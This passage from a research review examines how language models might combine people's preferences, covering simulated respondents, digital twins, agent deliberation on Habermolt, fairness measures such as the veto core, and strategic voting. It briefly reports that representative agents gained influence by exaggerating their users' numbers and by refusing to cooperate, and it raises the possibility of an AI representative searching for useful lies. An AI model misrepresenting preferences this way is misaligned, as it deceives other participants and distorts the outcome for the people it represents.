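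Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, give up on matching individuals altogether. Their system first generates a large pool of varied personas, favouring the kinds of description that produce the most varied answers. It then uses regression to choose a small panel and weight its members so that

$$r_{\text{pop}} \approx \sum_j w_j\, f_j$$

where $r_{\text{pop}}$ is the share of real people giving each answer, $f_j$ is persona $j$'s answer and $w_j$ is its weight. In tests on 14 rounds of a US survey panel, the weighted personas predicted the totals for questions that the researchers had held back, with an average squared error of 0.014. The cost was about 80 cents per survey.

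That is a good result for an inexpensive method that needs nobody's personal data. But an average squared error of 0.014 corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points, which could put support for A at 48 percent instead of 60. *Prompts to Proxies* also points out that different panels can reproduce the same totals, so a persona with a weight of 0.2 doesn't stand for any identifiable fifth of the town, and no parent could say whether it represents them correctly.

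### Life stories and interviews

Simulated people may be so alike partly because developers train chat models to behave like one helpful assistant. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that base models, which have not had this training, are better suited to simulation because they have learned from the writing of millions of people. Kang asks a base model an open question such as "Tell me about yourself", collects the life stories it writes, and matches them to survey respondents by demographics. Base models that continued from these stories reproduced the distribution of opinions in Pew's surveys better than earlier persona methods, including for under-represented groups.

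*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark on which the further training that turns a base model into an assistant also made models from several families less like people. Bang and colleagues had less success with Kang's type of life story. With these stories, the simulated people were inconsistent, and their opinions on unrelated issues were about a third less correlated than those of real people. However, Bang and colleagues used chat models, so they did not test Kang's main claim. Whether or not that claim holds, an invented life story with the right age and income does not describe a particular parent's actual life.

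The best evidence on simulating particular people comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which was revised in November 2026 with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, and two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, without being given that person's answer to the question it was predicting.

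| What the prediction used | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. The combination of interview and survey answers covered about two thirds of the distance from there to people's own consistency. It also improved the spread. Answers varied 87 percent as much as real people's, up from 70 percent with demographics alone, and the average correlation between pairs of questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, against 0.12 for real people. The simulations showed almost no liberal or conservative lean. (Three members of the team have since founded a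 company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.)

The result for self-written paragraphs should worry the district, which might well ask each parent to write one. But Park and colleagues' participants wrote about their background and personality, not the subjects of the survey, so a paragraph about local history and schooling would probably work better. A long interview may not be necessary, since the interview-based simulation still matched 67.1 percent of answers after the researchers removed a random 80 percent of each transcript.

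### When the question is new

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well "digital twins", simulations of real individuals, predicted those individuals' answers to new questions. Each twin had its person's answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

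On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Personas with only demographic information scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. Across participants, their answers correlated with the real ones at an average of 0.20, which is weak but higher than the 0.15 for demographic personas. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) notes that the twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

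Accuracy figures alone can therefore mislead, because a model that predicts a typical answer for everyone rarely makes large errors. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from personality questionnaires, where many models with low average error mostly made predictions close to those they would make for anyone.

The newer model in Park and colleagues' study may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, but how closely the information relates to the question probably matters too. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. In the economic games, where the model predicted what people did with money, interviews and surveys didn't help. The average error was 0.29 with both, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone.

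Twins can do better when the new question closely resembles the old ones. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from a list of 67 taken from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than a rule that assumed left-wing people always choose the left-wing candidate's policies and right-wing people the right-wing candidate's. Adding the predictions to a sample of real choices also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted. The district's task is much like this one, so the district would do better to have parents compare a few dozen sample answers about local history than to give them a personality test.

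Simulated people also tend to overreact. When Bang and colleagues showed simulated respondents a news-style message about a spending issue, demographic personas on one model shifted by 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for real people. Their improved personas still shifted by 0.39 to 0.48. A small change in how answer C describes the dissent could therefore change the result of a simulated vote without changing the real parents' views.

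### When simulated people talk to each other

Some designs have the simulated parents discuss a question before they vote. This introduces another error, because one model usually plays all the parents, and its own leanings can affect what each one says. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) isolated this effect by having groups of agents choose between two options independently and then debate them. Neither option was better, so any consistent preference had to come from a bias, and the groups did converge on biased choices.

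In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents playing Republicans changed their attitudes more during debates than agents playing Democrats did. The study suggests that the models' default attitudes were closer to the Democrats'. With one model, agents that were meant to be neutral often took a side and sometimes became more extreme than the partisan agents.

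These models are older than the one that showed almost no political lean in Park and colleagues' survey predictions. But that result concerns answers given without discussion, so it doesn't rule out drift in conversation. In the town, a debate that moved eleven of X's simulated parents to C would change a majority vote and could look like successful persuasion. The district could record the simulated ballots before and after the discussion and ask a few real parents whether the arguments had changed their minds too.

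### Do the real people have stable preferences?

So far this section has treated the real person's answer as the standard, but that answer may also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no opinion on what they are rating, or make one up on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, it is too early to ask how to combine their preferences.

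In two datasets, people rated chatbot answers or the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of pairs in one dataset and 36 percent in the other. One annotator gave the same exchange of hellos a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in a similar one. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

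Ghafouri and colleagues take this last result as a sign that inconsistency biases the data, because the inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings. Another explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators for quality control would then partly mean removing lenient ones, which would change whose values count. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves the trained model.

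Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, also found a lot of inconsistency but interpret it differently. Over three years, they asked people the same two-option question twice within a survey, with other questions in between. On average, 23 percent changed their answer. Neither better wording nor putting the same question before both versions made a significant difference. Jenke and King conclude that people mostly have real preferences on major issues but choose with some built-in randomness.

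Participants in one experiment voted in four separate races after being told that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice. Forty-five percent did not choose A every time, although nothing else distinguished the candidates. This suggests that people choose with some randomness even when they know the odds. However, splitting votes in an invented election is not quite the same as wavering about the history of one's own town.

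Asking people a question twice can't distinguish between these accounts. If everyone has a preferred answer and chooses it with probability $p$, the chance that a person gives two different answers is $2p(1-p)$, which is 23 percent when $p$ is about 0.87. The rate would also be 23 percent if 46 percent of people tossed a coin each time and the rest always gave the same answer. Asking ten times would distinguish between the accounts, as long as people didn't remember their earlier answers. About 24 percent of people would give the same answer all ten times if everyone were slightly random, and about 54 percent would if only some people were tossing coins.

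Ten repetitions are rarely practical, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining several checks: repeating a question, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and comparing the answer with the person's answers to related questions. A parent who usually prefers A across these checks, and whose related answers fit, has a preference with some noise. If the choice changes with the wording, the parent is probably making up an answer on the spot, and if there is no leaning at all, the parent probably has no view. These checks would not show whether two parents who consistently prefer the "fairer" answer mean different things by "fair", so the district would have to ask them.

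If Jenke and King are right, a parent's single real ballot would be wrong about one time in eight, so a model that learned the parent's usual leaning from many answers could represent that parent better. Giving more consistent answers than a real person would is a flaw in a model of public opinion, but not necessarily in a representative. However, the model would invent a view on questions where a parent has none, so the simulated ballot should include "no opinion".

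### Which errors a voting rule can correct

Random mistakes partly cancel when a rule counts many people, as long as the mistakes are about equally common in every group. A stated rule can also correct a known imbalance in who took part. If all of X's parents gave interviews but only half of Y's did, the district could count each of Y's ballots twice. A blended persona might make a similar adjustment, but nobody could check whether it had.

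Mistakes that the simulated voters share do not cancel out. If the model gives each parent the most typical ranking for their background, and X is the majority in every background, all hundred simulated ballots will be for A. The Borda count and the veto core would both choose C from the true ballots but A from the simulated ones, because the minority they would protect is missing. Simulating ten thousand parents in the same way would only make the wrong result look more certain.

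A rule that uses strength of feeling needs accurate ratings as well as accurate rankings. Suppose the model ranks every parent's options correctly but predicts that Y would rate A at 5 instead of 0. The Schulze method and the Borda count would give the same results as before, but the utilitarian sum would switch from C to A. Models tend to give flattened, middling answers, which would cause this kind of error. A district that chose the sum to protect people with strong objections would therefore need to ask those people for their ratings directly.

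## Which method produces a compromise the group prefers?

Even if the district could predict every parent's views perfectly, it would still have to choose between asking a model for one blended answer and holding a simulated vote. The obvious test is to let parents compare the answers from each method. Nobody seems to have done this for a shared assistant, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare methods on a similar task, usually writing a statement or policy for a group.

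These studies define a good compromise differently, and the definition can change the result, just as the voting rule can determine whether A or C wins in the town.

### A live vote against a single synthesis

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those where its notes seem sufficient, and writes a short opinion for its user. It can also propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. If an agent proposes a statement later, the site puts it in the middle of everyone's existing ranking until their agents next look at it. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions. Unlike the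 Habermas Machine, Habermolt never needs real people to vote.

Low and colleagues produced a group statement for each of ten of these discussions in ten ways. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared every statement with a baseline that a model had written in a single call after reading all the opinions. For each agent, a judge read the agent's notes and opinion and decided which statement represented that user better. It judged each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and only consistent verdicts counted. A method's representativeness is the share of these verdicts in its favour, so the baseline scores 0.50 by definition.

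The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for something that reads like an existing law.

| How the statement came about | Representativeness (GPT judge) | Representativeness (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single call, "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
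| Single call, "strongest position" | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Live site, Schulze method | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Live site, reward-model formula | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Agents rank 15 varied statements from one model | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Agents rank strong positions from one model | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents rank statements based on their own opinions | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
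| Same statements, a model picks the most acceptable of the top three | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Same statements, a model picks the most disagreeable | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Both judges ranked the live site's Schulze winner first for representativeness. That is encouraging for simulated voting, but it isn't a clean comparison between voting and blending, because the prompts also differed. The baseline model was told to give the position that a majority would actively endorse, without hedging or listing both sides. The site's agents were told to find common ground across all perspectives. In the town, the first prompt favors A and practically rules out C, while the second favors something like C. The agents also had weeks to propose statements, while the baseline was a single model call.

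The counting method made little difference. When Low and colleagues applied the standard reward-model formula to Habermolt's rankings, the winners scored only 0.05 lower with each judge. That formula ranks options much as the Borda count does, so in the town example it would pick C where the Schulze method picks A. The small gap on Habermolt may just mean that these ten discussions included few cases like the town's.

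The choice of candidates seems to have mattered much more. Votes over 15 statements from one model scored only 0.24 and 0.36, so they usually lost to the single synthesis. By contrast, Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election was the most valuable component of the Habermas Machine, but its 16 candidates were all attempts at a statement for the whole group. Habermolt's prompt asked for 15 statements that each took a different policy direction and appealed to a different coalition, and if each statement suited only one faction, a vote could only pick the most popular faction's statement.

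The representativeness score also favours majorities, because it is in effect a head-to-head vote against one fixed rival. If the baseline wrote C for the town, A would score 0.60 and look more representative, however much Y hated A. The score can also exaggerate weak preferences, because it leaves out inconsistent verdicts. If a judge gave consistent verdicts for only 20 of 100 agents, and 13 of those 20 favoured the new statement, the score would be 0.65, even though the judge's verdicts showed no clear preference for the other 80.

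### When the judges disagree

The most actionable statements came from a single call whose prompt asked for the most specific position the majority supports, including who should do what and by when. The GPT judge rated these statements much less representative than the baseline (0.26), while the Claude judge rated them much more representative (0.87).

Low and colleagues conclude that designers must trade representativeness against actionability, but only the GPT judge's scores show a steep trade-off. In the Claude judge's scores, the specific statements were nearly as representative as the Schulze winners and almost twice as actionable. The reasoning behind the conclusion is plausible, since a statement that names an actor or a deadline takes a position that some people won't share. The tutor has a similar problem, because "people remember these events in different ways" would offend few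 parents but teach pupils very little.

Separate evidence suggests that AI judges are least reliable at rating how well a text represents people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a judge trained to predict people's ratings of summaries of public opinion. The rank correlation between the judge's ordering of five language models and people's ordering was 1.00 for how informative the summaries were, 0.90 for neutrality, and only 0.60 for how well they represented people's views. These figures are rough because they cover only five models, but the Habermolt judges were general-purpose models without even this training.

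### Do the agents' opinions belong to their users?

Habermolt's judges compared each statement with an agent's notes and opinion rather than with the user's own view of it. The scores are therefore reliable only if the agents represented their users accurately, and the agents wrote suspiciously similar opinions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes, and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users.

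Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied (0.747). Agents with longer notes wrote, if anything, slightly more typical opinions. The lower figure for interviews comes from only 33 opinions, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Still, that lower figure fits the evidence from simulated surveys that what a model treats as a sensible answer can override the information it has about a person. Agents whose opinions are already alike will reach consensus easily, and their users may not know this.

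Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents, only 8 had revised one. The rest may have been content or may not have looked. Those who objected often said the agent had overstated their view. One changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Low and colleagues had only 15 such objections to study, and about half followed an email that singled out risky cases, so nobody knows how common the problem is. If a district gave each parent a simulated representative, it shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as approval.

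### How strongly could a coalition object?

Chooi and colleagues score a compromise by the strongest objection to it. Their version of the veto core has a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and blocking gets harder as it rises. A statement's critical $\varepsilon$ is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it:

$$\varepsilon^*(a) = \max\left(0,\; \max_{T}\left[\frac{|T|}{n} + \mu(S_T) - 1\right]\right)$$

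Here $T$ is a coalition, $n$ is the number of voters, and $\mu(S_T)$ is the share of statements that everyone in $T$ prefers to the statement $a$. A lower value is better, and zero means that no coalition has grounds to block $a$.

Suppose the town's three answers are equally common. Y has 40 percent of the voters and prefers two thirds of the answers to A, so A's critical $\varepsilon$ is $0.40 + 0.67 - 1$, or about 0.07. Everyone prefers C to B, so B's is 0.33. C's is zero because X has 60 percent of the voters but prefers only a third of the answers to C. Without B, A's would be zero and C's would be 0.10. The measure therefore depends on the list of possible answers, as the veto core does.

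To compare methods on this measure, Chooi and colleagues simulated voters using 815 adult profiles, each with details such as age, job, religion, personality and politics. For each of six political topics, they drew 100 profiles at a time and had GPT-5 mini play each person, writing one statement and ranking all 100. They gave the voting rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, as might happen in practice, then scored each winner against the full set.

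They also had a GPT model write its own common-ground statement, giving it varying amounts of information about the 20 voters. The table gives the mean critical $\varepsilon$ for abortion, one of the most divisive topics, and the average of the six topic means.

| Method | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
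| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |
| Statement picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
| Model knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |
| Model reads 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0131 |
| Model reads 20 statements and the rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0054 |
| Model reads the voters' profiles | 0.0030 | 0.0056 |

Under veto by consumption, all the voters wear down their least favourite remaining options at the same speed until only one is left. The rule always picks from the veto core of the ballots it is given, so its first place on a measure built from the veto core is unsurprising. The useful finding is that 20 voters and 20 statements were enough for it to do well among 100.

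Among the other rules, plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, because a statement can rank first for the most voters even though a large coalition opposes it. Borda did best of the familiar rules. The rules came out in the same order on real ballots from local elections, the Eurovision Song Contest and the Habermas Machine experiments, so the order doesn't depend on simulated voters.

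Most of the differences are small, though. With 100 voters and 100 statements, the score can only change in steps of 0.01, so Schulze's average of 0.0108 on abortion amounts to about one voter or one statement too many. Its winner scored below 0.01 in three quarters of those votes. One likely reason the differences are small is that the prompt told every simulated person to write a statement that bridges different views, so probably few candidates were as one-sided as A.

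A well-informed synthesis and a Schulze vote perform about equally well on this test. Chooi and colleagues say the model's own statements did better than several standard rules, including Schulze, and their figures clearly support this for abortion. But Schulze had the lower (better) score on four of the six topics, even against the two best-informed prompts, and Borda beat both prompts on every topic except abortion.

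The model that knew only the topic did better on five of the six topics than the one that had read 20 of the statements, which is surprising because knowing more about the voters shouldn't hurt. A possible explanation is that GPT models both wrote the statements and simulated the voters, so the simulated voters favored the kind of statement a GPT model produces by default. That would inflate the results for any blend the model wrote.

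Showing the model the voters' rankings was not an adequate replacement for counting them. In a further test, the model had to choose one of the 20 existing statements. Adding the rankings to the prompt made its choices worse on the three most divisive topics (from 0.0038 to 0.0143 on abortion) and better on the other three.

### When the voters are unlike the model

Chooi and colleagues suspected that a model's syntheses would fail when the voters leaned heavily to one side. They repeated the experiment with only conservative profiles and then with only progressive ones. These are the results for abortion:

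| Method | Conservative voters | Progressive voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| Model knows only the topic | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| Model reads 20 statements | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Model reads 20 statements and the rankings | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Model reads the voters' profiles | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Random statement from outside the vote | 0.1360 | 0.2205 |

A score of 0.2775 is a serious failure. A statement would get this score if 80 percent of the voters all preferred about 48 percent of the other statements to it. Three of the four prompts did worse for conservatives than a random statement did.

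The progressive voters were also one-sided, but the model served them nearly as well as it had served the mixed population. So the problem seems to be the distance between the voters' views and the model's default view, with one-sidedness doing no harm if the model already leans the same way. The gap was large on abortion and the environment, but on healthcare the model that knew only the topic did better for conservatives than for progressives.

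Access to the voters' profiles cut the score for conservatives from 0.2775 to 0.1065 (lower is better), though the veto rule still did about eighty times better. A district whose families are unusual compared with the model's training data should therefore be more wary of a blend than one whose families are typical.

The experiment makes the vote look safer than it would be in practice. The simulated rankings are defined as the voters' true preferences, so the experiment doesn't test how the voting rules perform when predictions are wrong. A district would get its simulated ballots from a model with the same defaults that made the synthesis worse.

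### Building a fair statement one token at a time

In all these methods, a model writes whole statements and any fairness rule comes afterwards. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the rule while the model is writing. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Blair and Larson represent each person by a copy of a model whose prompt contains that person's opinion. The more likely this copy is to write a given token next, the better the token fits that person. They then look for the statement $X$, with tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, that does best for whoever it suits least:

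$$\max_X \; \min_i \; \sum_t \log \pi_i(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that person $i$'s copy gives to the next token.

Suppose the tutor has written "The town's decision was" and has two candidates for the next word. X's copy gives "justified" a probability of 0.30 and "disputed" 0.10, while Y's copy gives them 0.01 and 0.25. The lowest probability is 0.01 for "justified" and 0.10 for "disputed", so the tutor writes "disputed". Choosing one word at a time can lead to evasive text, because an awkward word may begin a sentence that everybody could accept. Blair and Larson therefore use beam search, which keeps several promising drafts at once, or look a few tokens ahead before choosing one.

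Blair and Larson can prove more about lotteries than about single statements. If the system chooses the lottery over complete statements that maximises the Nash product of people's expected utilities, no coalition can do better with its proportional share of the probability. In the town example, when Y strongly dislikes A, this lottery always gives C, which X's members rate at 6. If X's sixty people put their 60 percent of the probability on A, their expected utility would also be $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, so they gain nothing by breaking away. The method is hard to compute because it has to list every possible statement. Blair and Larson checked the guarantee on a toy example with 81 possible texts. For longer texts they suggest choosing among larger chunks, but then the guarantee covers only the statements that those chunks can form.

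Single statements were scored by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, using the copy that gave the highest value. A perplexity of 2.87 means that this copy gave each token a typical probability of about 35 percent. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, perplexity averaged 2.87 for beam search, 4.18 for looking ahead, and 6.35 for the best of four ordinary samples. A version of the Habermas Machine built on the same model scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements, which a different model wrote, scored 15.69.

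These differences are large, but the test scored beam search on the quantity it optimises, using the same model that wrote the statements. In a second set of tests on five questions, Blair and Larson had GPT-4.1 rank statements from six methods on behalf of each person, and recorded the worst rank each method received for any person.

| Method | Average worst rank (1 is best, 6 is worst) |
|---|---|
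| Best of 50 samples | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 samples | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 samples | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 5.40 |
| Looking ahead | 5.80 |

With an outside judge, most of beam search's advantage disappeared. The simplest method won. It writes 50 complete statements and only then applies a stated fairness rule, keeping the statement that is best for the worst-off person. Together with the results from the Habermas Machine and Chooi and colleagues, this suggests that having many decent candidates and a clear rule for choosing among them matters more than having a clever way to write one.

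Probability is also a flawed measure of approval. A parent in X might accept a sentence about the dissenters but never have written it. Blair and Larson tested the link between probability and approval with 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements. The probabilities rose with people's ratings, and the link was stronger when the model was given more of each person's writing, but the correlation was still fairly low. A score of this kind is likely to favor familiar phrases over real agreement.

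### Asking people which process they prefer

So far, AI systems have done all the judging. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked real people instead. The 746 participants, recruited to match the US population on age, gender, race and political affiliation, each helped to divide a budget among four priorities on three different topics. On privacy, for example, they could fund consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, or paying people for theirs. Each participant went through three processes in random order:

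- In direct discussion, the participant debated the budget with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- With a representative, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in a similar debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with simulated people, and wrote the budget alone.

In the two debates, a neutral AI agent drafted the budget and revised it as the arguments went on. At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process, giving direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. All three differences were statistically significant. Participants also rated direct discussion and the representative as fairer than the single AI, but the fairness ratings of the first two did not differ significantly.

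Anthis and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that people would rather have their own representative than give their views to one model that blends them all. They report that representatives closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches the results of a standard questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. On the 10-point scale, representatives closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap, or about 53 percent.

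The comparison provides little evidence about voting, because no process used a voting rule. In all of them, a model decided how to turn the views into a budget. The experiment compares two kinds of implicit aggregation, one of which gives each person an advocate. People may have liked having an advocate, or just watching a debate, even if the budget was no better for them. Some participants felt that the agent had represented them accurately, while one felt that it had been "steamrolled". Participants' ratings of how accurately the agent had represented them explained almost none of the gap between the representative and direct discussion.

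Participants' satisfaction with the process also can't be used to judge which budget was the best compromise, because each group contained only one real person and the other four were simulated. Participants whose agents were instructed to be less cooperative liked having a representative more than speaking for themselves. That makes sense when the agent is taking money from simulated people's priorities. If all five members were real and had stubborn agents, they could not all gain, because the total budget is fixed.

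Simulated opponents may also agree too readily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each starting from one participant's original answer. About a fifth of the people had never posted anything, whereas the agents nearly always did. Even after allowing for this, the agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people. Agreement didn't make the agents' answers more accurate.

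Anthis and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier test, in which agents for simulated people wrote rules for governing large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest point allowed because the agents already agreed. The simulated people gave their own group's rules 4.65 out of 5 for representing their views, but they also gave 3.97 to rules from a group they had no part in. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed total forces people to disagree. A debate with four real neighbours about the town's history would probably be slower and less pleasant than one with four agents, so direct discussion might score lower than 7.6 with real people. Participants split about evenly between having a representative and talking directly to other humans, which they hadn't tried in the study.

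*Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) tested a different division of labour, in which a language model chose a rule for combining each group's preferences and that rule determined the recommendation. The study had 284 people rate the recommendations. For groups that contained a minority, raters were significantly more satisfied with the model's choice of rule than with majority rule. However, recommendations for a group involve much less than a town's history, and a district that let a model choose the rule case by case would lose the advantage of having announced it beforehand.

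### What gives a representative influence

In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues tested what makes an agent effective. They ran 5,947 budget debates among agents representing simulated people and randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one its simulated person wanted, on a scale from 0 (no spending in common) to 100 (identical). If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on four equal shares, the score is 80, because the group would have to move 20 percent of the budget to match that person's split.

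Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their person's preferences in numbers, or spoke later in each round. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them honestly. Whether an agent argued with logic or emotion made no difference. Among the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

In a repeat of the experiment with 6,000 debates among Gemini models, the final budget was on average a 75 percent match for what each simulated person wanted. The match was 69 percent when that person had no agent in the debate, so having an agent added about 6 points. Every 10 extra words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 added about 3.4 points, more than half as much as having an agent. Moving from the most to the least cooperative setting added about 3 points, and stating numbers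 added about 2.5. In this repeat, exaggerated numbers did about as well as honest ones.

These advantages have little to do with what the represented person wants or how much they care. Two parents with the same views could pull the tutor's answer by different amounts because one parent's agent wrote longer messages or spoke last. Voting prevents this at the counting stage because each ballot counts once. But a talkative agent could still influence which answers reach the ballot, and on Habermolt that seems to have mattered more than how the site counted the votes.

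## Who can manipulate, inspect or contest the result?

Counting each ballot once stops a talkative agent from gaining extra votes, but people can still fill in their ballots dishonestly. If everyone in the town is honest, the Borda count gives C 140 points, A 120 and B 40. Now suppose X's sixty members pretend to like C least and rank the answers A, B, C. A keeps its 120 points, B rises to 100, C falls to 80, and A wins. Only twenty-one of them need to lie for A to win, because each false ballot takes one point from C.

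Y might anticipate this and rank B first. B would then win with 140 points to A's 120 and C's 40, even though all hundred people prefer C to B.

### Almost every voting rule can reward a lie

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that nearly all ranked voting rules have this weakness. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any ranked voting rule that has at least three options, doesn't use chance, lets each option win with some set of ballots, and doesn't let one person always decide. Under any such rule, there is some set of ballots for which a single voter can get a result they prefer by lying about their ranking.

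Lying doesn't help in every election. Under the Schulze method, X has no reason to lie because A wins anyway, and Y can't overturn any of A's 60–40 victories. Under the proportional veto core, X's lie would leave B, X's real last choice, because Y's ballots would block A and X's false ballots would block C. A majority vote between only A and C gives nobody a reason to vote against their favourite, though somebody has to choose those two options.

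Some voting rules are harder to manipulate than others. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that used more than 100,000 neural networks to study manipulation in small elections. With limited information about the other voters, the networks found the Borda count relatively easy to manipulate and instant runoff relatively hard. The paper proposes a test for language models, in which a program tries every ballot the model could cast and works out which ones would get it a better result. It does not yet report how any model does. The results will matter to a town that gives each parent an AI representative, because a representative could search for useful lies that the parent would never have thought of.

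### Exaggeration works on averages too

Asking for ratings instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that Gibbard also proved a more general result, which covers methods in which people grade the options. Suppose the town's blend works like Harsanyi's impartial observer and averages the utilities people report. When Y strongly dislikes A, honest reports give C an average of 7.6, B 6.6 and A 6. If X's members report 0 for both C and B, A wins with 6 to C's 4 and B's 3.6. (Lowering only C would make B the winner.)

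Y can exaggerate as well. If Y only mildly dislikes A, A should win by 9.2 to 7.6, but Y can make C win by reporting 0 for A, which cuts A's average to 6. If everybody gives their favourite a 10 and everything else a 0, averaging becomes equivalent to plurality voting. The district then loses the information about how strongly people feel, which was the main reason for averaging utilities.

A blended persona that reads paragraphs is probably open to the same tactic, since a parent can easily write that A would be unbearable. Parents would find it harder to plan a manipulation than with a published formula, because they can't calculate how far a stronger paragraph would move the persona. The district would also find manipulation harder to notice. With the Borda count, published ballots would at least show that dozens of parents had ranked a vaguer version of C above C itself.

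One partial solution is to use the median. Suppose the district asks what share of the answer should cover the dissent, and X's members all say 10 percent while Y's all say 50. The average is 26. If Y's members claim to want 100, the average rises to 46, close to what they really want. The median is 10 in both cases. Anyone above the median can move it only by giving a number below it, which takes it further from what they want. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) recommends the median partly for this reason. But when a town has two camps, the median is whatever the larger one asks for, so Y would have no reason to lie but also no influence.

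The median can also produce contradictory results when questions depend on each other. Suppose parents vote on three statements: the dissenters' evidence is sound; if it is sound, the tutor should teach it; and the tutor should teach it. A third of the parents accept all three statements, another third accept only the first, and the rest accept only the second. Majorities then accept the first two statements but reject the third, even though it follows from them.

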